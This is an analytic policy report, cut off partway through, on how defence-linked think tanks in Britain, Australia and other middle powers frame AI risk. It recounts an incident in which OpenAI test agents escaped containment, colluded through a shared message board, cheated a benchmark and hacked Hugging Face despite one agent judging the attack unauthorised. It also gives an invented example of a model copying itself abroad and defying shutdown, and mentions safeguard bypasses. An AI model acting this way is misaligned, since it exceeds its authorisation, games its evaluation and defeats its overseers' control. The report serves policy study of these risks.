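# How Defence-Linked Think Tanks in Middle Powers Describe AI Risk

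## The institutes, the states and the kinds of AI risk

A defence-linked think tank is a policy institute tied to a defence or security establishment through its funding, founders, staff or main readership. Examples include the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) in Canberra and the Manohar Parrikar Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses (MP-IDSA) in New Delhi. These institutes have long written about armies, alliances and nuclear weapons. In recent years they have also written about artificial intelligence, and some of their authors now discuss whether people could lose control of it.

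American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most capable AI models, so Britain, Australia, India, Canada, Switzerland, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Pakistan cannot set the pace of development. Their diplomats still take part in the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023, in the separate negotiations on AI in armed forces, or in both. An official preparing for those talks may well consult a defence institute's paper. The official will seek a bigger budget if the paper describes the danger as a rival's lead, but more money would not address the danger if the paper describes a machine that nobody can stop.

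### What makes a think tank defence-linked

Scholars have never agreed on what a think tank is, according to James McGann, who spent much of his career classifying them, in Brookings' *Think Tanks and Governance in the United States* (2016). They disagree mainly about independence. American writers often make independence from government part of the definition, which the political scientist Diane Stone, whom McGann cites, considers "a peculiarly Anglo-American predilection". Some countries legally require a ministry to sponsor any think tank, so under a strict test those countries would have none. McGann instead sorts institutes by affiliation into seven types. These range from autonomous institutes to government-affiliated ones, which are part of the state, and quasi-governmental ones, which are funded entirely by government grants and contracts but sit outside the government's formal structure.

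Defence institutes appear in several of these types, so it helps to look at each tie separately. Money is the easiest to measure. Peter Varghese, a former head of Australia's foreign ministry, reviewed this funding for his government in *Independent Review of Commonwealth funding for strategic policy work* (2024). He found that Canberra had spent about A$200 million on outside national-security research, events and training between 2019 and 2023, and that the Department of Defence had supplied half of it. He also distinguished operating funding, which pays for salaries and rent, from fees for a particular piece of work. An institute may have to close if it loses its operating funding, whereas losing a fee ends a single project.

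The other ties are harder to measure. The Duke of Wellington founded RUSI in 1831 for the study of military science, but that origin is weak evidence of who pays for its AI research today. Staff move between ministries and institutes, and Varghese wants them to do so more, with more secondments and government-sponsored security clearances. An institute may also take little defence money and still write mainly for military readers.

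No single tie works as a test. In *No such thing as a free donation?*, Egeland and Pelopidas surveyed the funding of 45 of the world's leading think tanks and found that effectively all of them took money from nuclear-weapons contractors or from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence. Counting any such money would make almost every large foreign-policy institute in the world "defence-linked", while counting only institutes inside the state would exclude RUSI, a registered charity. A workable rule is to count an institute when at least one of the four ties is lasting and substantial.

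Researchers and institutes disagree about whether these ties influence what the institutes write. Egeland and Pelopidas also interviewed people in the field and concluded that this kind of funding has real effects on intellectual freedom. Institutes reject that inference. *Varghese review will undermine think tank independence*, published in ASPI's own magazine, The Strategist, defended the institute as independent of the government of the day. The evidence on nuclear policy does not automatically apply to AI, but it justifies checking the suspicion that institutes close to a defence ministry will favour dangers that defence spending can address.

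### Middle powers

"Middle power" is an old term with no settled meaning. The Italian diplomat Giovanni Botero used a version of it in the sixteenth century, and Canadian and Australian officials revived it in the 1940s when they wanted a larger role in the new United Nations. *Is anyone a middle power?* (Robertson and Carr, 2023) identifies four rival definitions since then, based on a state's role in keeping international peace and stability, its rank in wealth or arms, its conduct (liberal, cooperative and supportive of multilateral institutions), or whether it claims the title.

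The choice of definition determines which states count as middle powers. Pakistan has the world's fifth-largest population, yet scholars usually leave it out. Canada and Australia, the textbook cases, generally rank between eighth and fifteenth in the world, well above the middle of some 195 states. Two specialists would use the term only for those two countries and call India an "awkward power". Robertson and Carr examined six states that claim the label, including South Korea, and found that the theory no longer helps explain how they behave. They want scholars to retire it. Higgott (2026), who helped write the standard account of middle powers by their conduct, now considers the picture of the "good international citizen" outdated and always overstated.

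Patrick (2026), in *The Middle Power Moment*, keeps the term "middle power" because such states might together sustain international cooperation while Washington and Beijing do not. He accepts that there is no agreed definition or list, and that some governments may resist the label, India because it expects to be a great power and Britain because it was one and still holds a permanent seat on the UN Security Council.

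For AI, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) use a narrower test in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. They ask whether a frontier developer, meaning a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models, has its headquarters in the country. Their threshold comes from a Californian law that treats a model as "frontier" if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations. Canada is a borderline case because the Canadian company Cohere trains general-purpose models below that threshold. A state without a frontier developer must govern "models built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax", though such states still have influence as large markets, regional rule-makers and parties to international talks.

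In this report, a middle power is a state with real diplomatic, economic or military weight that does not develop the most capable AI models itself. The definition does not require good conduct, so it includes Pakistan. Some cases are borderline. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, though it belongs to an American company. Singapore and Switzerland are small, and their weight is financial and diplomatic.

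### Five dangers under one name

Authors who write "AI risk" may have any of five dangers in mind.

Falling behind is the fear that a rival will gain a lasting advantage by building or adopting AI sooner. Nothing goes wrong with the AI in this picture; the trouble is that somebody else has it. Authors who see AI mainly as a source of economic and technological standing use a competitiveness framing, and those who see it mainly as military advantage that discourages or invites attack use a deterrence framing. (A framing is the way an author defines a problem: what the harm is, who or what causes it, and what should be done.)

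Military escalation means fighting that starts, spreads or intensifies because armed forces use AI. Software that recommends targets can shorten the time a commander has to think, so a false alarm that a person might have caught in ten minutes may get through if there is only one. Writers use the phrase "arms race" for both this fear and the fear of falling behind, although those who fear escalation want limits on adoption and those who fear falling behind want it to go faster.

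Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, for example by attacking computer networks or developing a biological weapon. Dependence on foreign models means that hospitals, banks and ministries come to rely on AI that a company abroad can withdraw, reprice or alter, perhaps on its own government's orders. The usual response is sovereign AI, which is a state's control over the models, data, chips and computing centres it needs.

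Loss of control means that people can no longer stop or correct an AI system that is acting against their intentions. One possible cause is misalignment, in which the system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, expects control to be lost gradually (*Q&A*, 2026). A model might first withhold information, later mislead its operators and only then act against them, while behaving normally most of the time. Three of the institute's researchers propose five levels of severity for tracking this, and the step from the third to the fourth depends on whether people can still reverse the damage. One of them, Steven Kelly, says security specialists should care because the danger would threaten human control of human affairs "regardless of which nation develops it". This differs from the usual approach to national security,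 which first asks which side has the weapon.

The list differs from the one that AI scientists use. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the scientific survey that governments commissioned after Bletchley Park. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including every country considered here except Pakistan, nominated advisers to it. The survey covers malicious use, malfunctions (which include loss of control) and systemic risks such as damage to labour markets. It has no chapter on military use or on losing a technological race. Both are major concerns for defence institutes, so a reader comparing the two literatures can easily mistake a difference of subject for a disagreement.

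Catastrophe describes the scale of harm, so it is not a sixth kind of risk. A risk is catastrophic if its harm could match that of a pandemic, a nuclear war or human extinction. Misuse, escalation and loss of control could all cause harm on that scale. Falling behind and dependence seldom would on their own, although an author can link them to a lost war.

The yardstick owes much to a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published in May 2023. Its signatories, including hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. They did not say how extinction might come about. The statement's brevity made it easy for people with different fears to sign, but it also means that a citation doesn't show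 which danger a writer has in mind. An institute author who quotes it may be worried about a terrorist with an engineered virus or about a model that nobody can switch off.

### Five questions for each text

Because the same words carry different fears, counting words is a poor way to read this literature. Five questions work better:

1. What harm does the author describe?
2. Who or what causes it?
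3. Whom does the author want to protect?
4. What remedy does the author propose?
5. Is the author a member of the institute's staff, a guest or an official?

Two invented passages show how the questions work. Suppose a research fellow on an institute's staff, a former air force officer, writes the following.

> The AI arms race has begun and we are losing it. Our neighbour's air force has software that finds targets in seconds, while ours is waiting for a committee to approve a pilot project. An enemy who sees that gap will be tempted to test it. Parliament should triple the budget for military AI and let commanders buy commercial systems directly.

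The officer warns that the country's weakness invites attack. The officer blames this risk on the neighbour and on slow procurement at home, and sees AI as something the country lacks. To protect the nation, the officer proposes funding and quicker purchasing. This is a deterrence framing, and because the officer is on the staff, it is evidence of how people inside the institute think.

The officer could instead have written that software which finds targets in seconds leaves neither air force time to check a false alarm. The harm would then be escalation, caused by speed on both sides, and the people at risk would include those in the neighbouring country. A hotline would make more sense than a tripled budget. Either version could use the term "arms race".

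The second passage is a guest commentary by a university computer scientist.

> Last month a model being tested in a laboratory copied itself to rented computers abroad and kept working after its developers ordered it to stop. Nobody had asked it to do this. We may not find the next one in time, and if we don't, borders will not protect us. Governments, including rivals, should forbid the training of more capable systems until inspectors can confirm that people are able to shut them down.

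The harm in this passage is loss of control, with a hint of catastrophe in the remark about borders. The causes are the model's own unintended behaviour and a company that could not contain it. The scientist wants to protect everyone and asks for an agreement between rivals. The scientist is a guest, so the passage is weaker evidence about the institute than the same argument from its director would be, though it does show that the institute's editors found the argument worth printing. A minister's speech on the institute's website would be evidence about the government.

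If the scientist had instead ended by asking for a national model, to avoid relying on foreign laboratories, the passage would still mention loss of control. But its proposal would be sovereign AI, which does nothing to make a model easier to stop. The proposed remedy is therefore a check on the first answer. When an author raises several dangers, the recommendations usually address the main one.

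### Two events of 2026

Many of the texts respond to two events that are less than four months apart.

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it did not plan to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The model found nearly all of the flaws without human guidance, and worked out how to exploit many of them. Anthropic gave partners access so that they could repair their systems before others acquired similar tools. All the partners it named, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, are American. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations, which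 it did not name.

On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). By then the first partners had found over 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. In October it opened a wider programme, with three tiers of access, for security professionals who qualify.

Access was restricted to prevent misuse, but the restriction raised other dangers for middle powers. *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have agency?* (2026), a short comment published by the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House the day after the June expansion, covers misuse, dependence and falling behind. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had received access and published an evaluation, and Anthropic had offered access to the European Union. Most other governments and central banks had no access,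 and the comment describes a fear that they would come to depend on American firms for their cybersecurity.

Anthropic's announcement is not a neutral source either. In its warning about misuse, the company also made a competitiveness argument, that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead" in AI. It had a product to sell, and a few weeks later it announced plans to list its shares.

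The July event was of a different kind. On 16 July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed a break-in. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous system of AI agents ran the whole attack and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company did not yet know whose agents they were. Its staff wrote of an "attacker" and speculated about which model the attacker had used.

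Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said the agents were its own. The company had been testing several models on a hacking benchmark, with some of the usual safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The agents got out of the closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to obtain the test solutions. The answer to the second of the five questions therefore changed between 16 July and 21 July. Commentators who wrote between those dates had good reason to treat the break-in as misuse.

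OpenAI published the full account on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company described the agents' behaviour as misaligned with their assigned tasks and called the incident a "warning shot", evidence that AI agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". Agents that should have worked separately had set up a shared message board and divided the work. Most already had the correct answers by cheating, but carried on because they had misjudged how the test was scored.

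The incident falls short of loss of control as the Institute for Security and Technology defines it, which is when operators can no longer prevent or constrain the outcome. Hugging Face's staff detected and stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI shut down the test and locked the main model away. OpenAI had also asked its models to hack and had turned off safeguards, so a sceptic could see the affair as a badly run experiment. Other details are more worrying. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, and the attack went on. A team inside OpenAI had seen agents using the message board and the internet in late May, but the managers who handled a related outage in early July did not know what it meant. This is close to the gradual slide that the institute's researchers had described in February.

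The attack also showed the risk of depending on commercial AI providers. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse it with leading commercial models, the providers' safety filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests. The staff turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run, and advised other defenders to have such a model ready on their own machines. This is a strong example for advocates of sovereign AI, although most people would classify the incident as loss of control.

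### Limits of the selection

The country sections discuss a biased selection of institute texts, most of them in English. This matters little for Britain and Australia, but Japanese, South Korean and Israeli institutes also write in their own languages for readers at home, and their English publications are often meant for allies and foreign specialists. An institute could sound more cooperative or more worried in one language than in the other.

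The texts were chosen for their relevance to AI risk. A paper on drone procurement that never mentions AI risk is left out, while a short commentary on superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field) is included. The selection will therefore make talk of catastrophe look more common than it is, and it cannot show what share of an institute's output deals with loss of control. Some countries are also covered by more texts than others. A finding about a country with only a few texts rests on the judgement of a few authors, and one new paper could overturn it.

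Some of the most influential work is not public. McGann notes in his chapter for Brookings that research done under government contract often reaches only the agency that paid for it, and Varghese withheld the full list of Australian agreements because some details were classified or commercially sensitive. An institute may privately warn a ministry about a danger it never mentions publicly, or publish warnings that its private clients never asked for.

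## Britain: RUSI between the deployment race and a ban on superintelligence

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) published two commentaries in 2026 with different recommendations for British AI policy. In February, three guest authors argued that Britain and Canada should leave the most powerful models to the superpowers and adopt AI faster in their economies and armed forces. In June, a former defence secretary, also writing as a guest, called for a law against building superintelligence. The views of RUSI's own researchers are closer to those of the February authors.

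### RUSI's ties to defence

RUSI's people and purpose tie it to the defence establishment more clearly than its funding does. Its charitable purpose is "the promotion and advancement of Naval and Military Science and Literature". According to RUSI's *Annual Report of the Trustees* (2025), the King is its patron, and its trustees include General Sir Nick Carter, a former head of the armed forces; Admiral Sir Philip Jones, a former head of the Royal Navy; and Sir Alexander Younger, a former head of MI6. The Chief of the Defence Staff gives an annual lecture there. RUSI also trains military officers and civil servants and sends private papers to senior officials.

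RUSI's income was £16.6 million in the year to March 2025. Research brought in 74% of it, and the trustees want to rely less on that income. RUSI's *Funding* page states that it receives no core government funding and "adopts no corporate view", so its researchers speak only for themselves. The government funds individual projects through contracts and grants, which came to about £2.4 million of £18.7 million in the year to March 2024, or 13%, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history*. Consolidate's *The Royal United Services Institute* lists a £410,500 contract that the Ministry of Defence awarded in May 2025 for research on the army's future. These payments are fees in Varghese's sense, not operating funding.

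### How RUSI defines its AI work

On its topic page, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and National Security*, RUSI writes that its work focuses on "how to secure a strategic advantage" with AI at a time of geopolitical tension. Its staff study target identification, AI in defence systems and the detection of insider threats, as well as the effects of AI on cyber security, finance and climate. RUSI also cautions that people can use AI maliciously and that AI can have unintended consequences, but it presents both as risks a state must accept if it wants the advantage. The page therefore treats risk as a limit on the pursuit of AI, which is its main subject.

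RUSI seems to use the phrase "unintended consequences" narrowly, although it could cover loss of control. Kenneth Payne, a professor and RUSI senior associate fellow, is the lead author of its briefing *AI Technologies and National Security*. The overview refers to unintended consequences in warfare alongside the erosion of democratic norms, and the goal is a Britain that is "both competitive and ethical" in adopting AI. The framing is mainly about deterrence and competitiveness, with ethical conditions attached. The trustees set out five areas for future research in their 2025 report, and the technology area covers the battlefield and the armed forces.

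### The deployment race

Broderick McDonald, Connor Attridge and Alexandra MacEachern wrote the February text, *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, which carries RUSI's usual disclaimer that the views are the authors' own. They argue that Britain and Canada cannot match American or Chinese resources, and should therefore stop trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) and concentrate on using AI in farming, shipbuilding, healthcare and defence. For most of these jobs, they say, a model close to the best available is good enough if an organisation integrates it well into its work. They make an exception for a few military tasks in which milliseconds may count.

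They propose a partnership between the two countries with five parts:

- a joint fund for defence AI that is ready to field;
- shared procurement and standards, to create a market closer in size to those of the great powers;
- joint testing of AI systems;
- shared military trials and war games;
- an exchange of specialists, with a new visa and better civil service pay in Canada.

Allies in Europe and Asia could join later. The fear behind the paper comes from the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, who said at Davos that democracies must avoid a forced choice "between hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning dominant states and the giant companies that run the world's computing centres.

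McDonald and colleagues include safety in this plan because people will not accept AI they do not trust, and they call safety "the tracks on which it progresses". They mention existential risk once, as something pooled testing would help address, but do not explain what the risk is or how testing would reduce it.

The plan depends on someone else supplying the models. In June 2026 the American government made Anthropic withdraw its two strongest models, Mythos and Fable, from foreign users. In the debate recorded in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from Parliament's official record, Hansard, one peer said the company had been given less than 90 minutes. Another attributed the order to security flaws, and the minister confirmed that the models were by then unavailable in the United States too. Joint procurement would make Britain and Canada bigger customers, but it would not let them overrule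 the American government.

The five-part plan can be partly defended. If a model near the frontier is good enough, a downloadable one might be too, and no foreign government can switch off a copy already running in Britain. However, many of the best downloadable models are Chinese. Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, told the same debate that Britain should not rely on those either, and argued that the institute could lead a team to train a British model for millions of pounds. The plan does not include such a model.

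A second weakness is that standards for safe deployment cover only the systems that buyers deploy. No buyer had deployed the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, so shared standards for hospitals and shipyards would not have applied to them.

### Browne's case for a ban

Des Browne ran the Ministry of Defence from 2006 to 2008 and later worked on nuclear disarmament. On 26 January 2026, according to Parallel Parliament, a website that reprints debates, he asked a minister in the House of Lords whether existing regulatory structures were adequate for AI. He retired from the Lords four weeks later. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, he writes that he used to consider nuclear war the greatest threat to humanity and now sees superintelligence as a threat of similar scale.

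Browne begins by noting that leading scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of the largest AI companies have warned that superintelligence could end humanity. The companies are still trying to build it, and no one knows how to control a system more intelligent than its makers. Browne concludes that governments should prevent the development of superintelligence. Britain should ban it at home and then assemble a coalition of states to ban it everywhere. He thinks Britain has the standing to lead because it held the first AI summit and set up the first government institute to test advanced models. But that institute relies on companies' consent, and he argues that it cannot defend the country against a superintelligence built at home or abroad.

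The June debate supports his point about consent. A peer said that the institute had found ways around Fable's safeguards before the model's launch, including one that gave access to instructions for producing dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released it anyway. The peer asked for a legal power to delay such releases. The minister replied that the institute had tested the models and advised British companies, and that sector regulators were best placed to judge the risks.

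Browne also uses the language of sovereignty. Ministers use "sovereign AI" to mean leverage over parts of the supply chain, and have put £1.6 billion into British AI companies and hardware. Browne agrees that sovereignty matters but defines it as humanity remaining in control of AI. A defence audience that cares about sovereignty can accept his conclusion without having to adopt new terms, though no amount of British computing power would provide the control he wants.

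The proposal comes from an earlier call to prohibit superintelligence, which Browne, Hinton, Bengio and more than 800 other prominent people signed in October 2025. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, organised it. On 29 January 2026, Baroness Foster told a Lords debate on a moratorium that more than 100,000 members of the public had also signed (Hansard, 2026). The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be safe and the public strongly supports building it. Neither the call nor Browne's commentary specifies who would decide whether these conditions had been met, so a government that wanted to build superintelligence could find scientists to say that they had.

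### Testing the nuclear analogy

Browne's best historical example is the first atomic test, in 1945. Some of the scientists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. Browne writes that AI scientists are reporting the opposite, because they have no method of control in sight.

The example shows a responsible decision to proceed, in which physicists identified one mechanism and worked out whether it could happen. Nobody can yet do this for superintelligence. But the lack of a safety calculation does not show that disaster is likely, and Browne moves quickly from one to the other. He also assumes that companies can build superintelligence. In the January debate, Tarassenko reported that experts disagreed, with Yann LeCun placing it a long way off and Hinton much closer. Events since have favoured those who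 expected rapid progress. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament on 7 September that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well above that trend (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*).

Browne is more persuasive where he says the nuclear analogy fails. A nuclear weapon cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist being switched off, and he expects superintelligent systems to do all three. If he is right, deterrence, the standard remedy of defence ministries, stops working. It depends on leaders who fear retaliation and can hold their own forces back, and a company that has lost control of its system cannot guarantee what the system will do.

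The nuclear analogy is weakest on enforcement. Lord Markham, a Conservative, said in January that nuclear weapons need enriched uranium and large, visible facilities, and that North Korea built them anyway. He thinks superintelligence would need fewer resources and be easier to hide, even for a group like al-Qaeda. The al-Qaeda example is far-fetched while the strongest models are trained in enormous data centres that inspectors could find. But if future advances depend less on computing power, the sites will be harder to identify, and a treaty that relies on counting chips will miss more of them.

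Other speakers offered better precedents than the bomb. Lord Hunt, who had called the debate, recalled that the Warnock committee on human fertilisation proposed a 14-day limit on embryo experiments when scientists could keep embryos alive for only two days. The most important similarity to Browne's case is that the rule came before the capability. The cases differ in that militaries never expected embryo research to help them win a war.

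### Does a ban serve every state?

Browne writes that no state has an interest in a technology which nobody can control, so all governments should in principle be able to agree. He is right about that outcome, but a government might still see an interest in trying to build the technology, because it cannot know in advance whether it will lose control. If it put the chance of losing control at one in ten, it might go ahead in the hope of a lasting lead over its rivals, while exposing every other country to the same danger.

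Markham reasoned much like that. He acknowledged that serious people speak of a risk of about 10% and called this significant, but he still opposed a one-sided moratorium because whoever gets there first would probably take everything. Browne would reply that nobody wins if the builder cannot control the system. Their dispute is over how likely that is. Governments need a treaty because they disagree about the odds, and that disagreement also makes a treaty hard to negotiate. If they were all sure Browne is right, they would hardly need one with each other, except to police companies and the reckless.

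Baroness Neville-Jones, a former security minister, agreed with the aim and thought a moratorium highly desirable, but did not expect one in the short term while Donald Trump was president. Tarassenko called a moratorium unenforceable. He preferred a commission on the ethics of superintelligence, and a consultation that would include the option of legally requiring companies to open their models to testers.

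Markham's objection to a one-sided ban has less force for Britain than he suggests. If McDonald and colleagues are right in their February commentary that Britain should not try to build general AI, a British ban would stop little that Britain was going to do. A government could follow both commentaries by using narrow systems in its shipyards and outlawing superintelligence. The exception is Google DeepMind, which McDonald and colleagues count among Britain's main strengths. Browne does not mention where it is based. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said at Davos in January that he would support a pause if every other country and company joined in. A British ban would bind his laboratory alone, and its American owner could move the work abroad.

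### An earlier sceptic, and the software flaws

RUSI has also published the case against this kind of alarm. Tom Johansmeyer's *AI and Cyber*, written in early 2025 soon after the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek, carries the same disclaimer as the guest texts and compares fear of AI with fear of cyber war. In 1993 two analysts at RAND, an American research organisation, announced that cyberwar was coming. Nearly twenty years later the scholar Thomas Rid concluded that it had never happened and was unlikely to, but the fear kept growing. Johansmeyer says writers on AI likewise fill their predictions with "could" and "may" and rush to treat an uncertain danger as a security emergency. He warns that governments which respond with deterrence may cause needless escalation, and that talk of extinction draws attention away from Russia, food security and natural disasters.

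His criticism concerns claims about misuse in cyberspace. He describes the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement as a warning about misuse, although it names no cause. His argument so has little bearing on Browne's, which concerns a system that escapes its owners. On cyber misuse, he asked for evidence in place of conjecture, and in 2026 there was plenty, first from Mythos Preview and then from the July break-in. None of it was a catastrophe, so his caution about the largest predictions still holds. He also expected AI to help defenders, and Mythos Preview did help Anthropic's partners.

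Aybars Tuncdogan, another guest, discusses the same capability in *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026). He reports that Mythos helped to find 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, where an earlier Claude model had found 22. An attack on an unknown browser flaw can sell for a few hundred thousand to several million dollars, because finding such a flaw used to take an expert months or years. OpenAI and a Chinese security company have similar tools, so Tuncdogan expects the ability to spread whatever Anthropic does. He thinks the worst danger will pass once defenders adopt the tools too, as they did with the automated hacking software of the 2000s.

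That forecast assumes that defenders can get the tools. Tuncdogan lists supplier policy, pricing, safety rules and export controls among the things that could cut Britain off, and the June order was one example. He recommends using the best commercial models for ordinary work and British or open-source models for the most sensitive code. A platform under British control would select between them and make it easy to change supplier. He supplies part of what the February plan lacks, but he deals with misuse and dependence and does not consider whether the models themselves might act against their users.

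### CETaS and the Council on Geostrategy

Staff writing at two other British institutes leans strongly towards gaining an advantage from AI. The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) is part of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI. Its team meets government and industry partners every quarter (Stockwell, Lloyd and Janjeva, 2026, *CETaS Outlook*). In April 2026 CETaS published a study of 15 emerging approaches to building AI. *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race* (Horton, 2026) reports that the researchers expect future progress to come more from combining these approaches than from making systems larger, although access to large computing centres will still separate leading countries from the rest. They recommend deeper technical skills, faster adoption, secure sites for testing advanced systems and a permanent government team to assess new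 kinds of AI.

Ardi Janjeva, a senior research associate at CETaS, said that if Britain waits for the effects to appear, "we lose our ability to shape outcomes and thus our strategic advantage". The researchers also expect AI to automate parts of AI research, which could greatly speed up discovery. Horton presents this as a reason for the state to become more agile. Seven months later the prime minister described the same prospect as a dangerous tipping point.

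The Council on Geostrategy, a London think tank, goes further in *AI power and British strategy* (2024). The paper treats AI as a resource like steel or electricity and calls for a "National AI Enterprise" under the prime minister's direct oversight. It argues that future deterrence will depend on computing power as much as on weapons. The executive summary describes the danger as falling behind. In his foreword, Lord Hague, a senior vice-president of RUSI and former foreign secretary, names other dangers, including terrorists using AI to build bioweapons. He argues that Britain and the West must respond by leading in AI. This would stop an autocracy from pulling ahead, but would not by itself prevent terrorists from misusing Western models.

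The council's *Ethics and Funding* page lists the arms company Lockheed Martin among donors of £75,000 or more in 2024, BAE Systems and the Royal Navy in the next band down, and the Ministry of Defence in a lower one. These funders would benefit from the policy the paper recommends, though this does not show that they influenced the recommendation. The authors may have attracted such donors because they already held these views. RUSI also takes defence money, yet it published Browne.

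### The renamed institute and the government's answer

The government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on the most serious risks, not bias or freedom of speech. In a December 2025 written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2025) described the institute's role as building evidence on risks "with serious security implications", such as help with chemical and biological weapons.

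Loss of control remained one of the institute's concerns after it was renamed. Baroness Lloyd, the minister who answered the January debate, said that one of the institute's priorities was to track abilities that could help AI evade human control, and that it supported a £15 million programme of alignment research. The head of MI5 had already warned, in a speech quoted by the House of Lords Library, of autonomous systems "which may evade human oversight and control". That warning is more explicit than anything on RUSI's topic page.

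No minister seems to have replied to Browne's commentary directly, but the government has answered both of his proposals. Lloyd told the January debate that regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use. She closed with an argument similar to the February paper's, that Britain's resilience and strategic advantage rest on "being competitive in an AI-enabled world".

In September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that, like Browne's plan, would ban superintelligence in Britain and require ministers to seek a global ban. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. ControlAI's *UK ASI Security Bill* defines superintelligence to include any AI system able to cause serious damage to British security by displacing or subverting the armed forces, the government or the intelligence services. This definition puts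 loss of control in terms of national defence. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support.

Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the government declined to back the bill but was exploring narrower measures on national security. That week the government also rejected an emergency "kill switch" for dangerous models, because blocking a model in Britain would do little if it remained available or companies developed it elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report. The same objection applies to a British ban. Browne accepts that Britain cannot solve the problem alone and sees the domestic law as a way to get other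 countries to listen. The objection therefore counts against his plan only if the coalition never forms.

Ministers had meanwhile moved closer to his diagnosis. In his September statement, Narayan told Parliament that AI agents had taken "consequential actions beyond what their operators intended", in incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had reported. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that a month later the government was still struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address. On 30 November Burnham said that nations must rally behind the principle that humans always retain control of AI, and promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails for the compact: people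 should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and incidents, independent experts should check their work, and the public should have confidence that AI serves good ends.

Burnham proposed guardrails rather than a ban, so a company could keep building more capable systems while experts checked its precautions. Browne would have the company stop until scientists agreed that the work was safe and the public consented.

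## Australia: ASPI and the move from outside warnings to staff arguments

In 2025 The Strategist, the magazine of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), carried several warnings that people could lose control of AI, the most detailed from a charity that campaigns on the subject. In July 2026 ASPI's executive director and the head of its AI programme made a similar argument in their own names, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They called for a global regime, although the programme head also wants the United States to outcompete China.

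### An institute that the government owns

ASPI is closer to the state than RUSI is. John Howard's government set it up in 2001 as a Commonwealth-owned company to give ministers defence advice from outside the Department of Defence. But the department has paid part of its running costs ever since. In Varghese's terms this is operating funding, which RUSI says it does not get from the British government. ASPI also earns money from commissioned research and sponsorship, and its funders have included arms manufacturers, technology companies and the American government.

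Disputes over ASPI's independence have mostly been about China. In 2020 the Chinese embassy in Canberra listed the funding of an "anti-China" think tank among its grievances with Australia, and critics at home have accused ASPI of siding with the United States. ASPI's leaders worry more about pressure from the Australian government. Varghese recommended that the government stop funding ASPI's Washington office, and The Strategist then published a defence of the institute's independence.

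ASPI's history gives it an obvious reason to write about Chinese AI, but a weaker one to write about a danger that defence spending would not reduce. Outsiders raised that danger before its staff did.

### A charity's survey in ASPI's magazine

Greg Sadler runs Good Ancestors, an Australian charity that develops and promotes AI safety policy, and is the spokesperson for the campaign Australians for AI Safety. He wrote for The Strategist several times in 2025. In April, in *As Tensions Grow, an Australian AI Safety Institute is a No-Brainer*, he complained that Australia was the only signatory of the Seoul Declaration, agreed at the 2024 AI summit, that had not kept its promise to create a safety institute.

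In September 2025, Sadler and Luke Freeman reported a survey of 64 experts in *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps*, an article in ASPI's magazine, The Strategist. They refer to "our new report", which readers could easily take for ASPI's own. Good Ancestors had published it on 19 August as the *Australian AI Legislation Stress Test*, with Sadler as lead author and Freeman as co-author.

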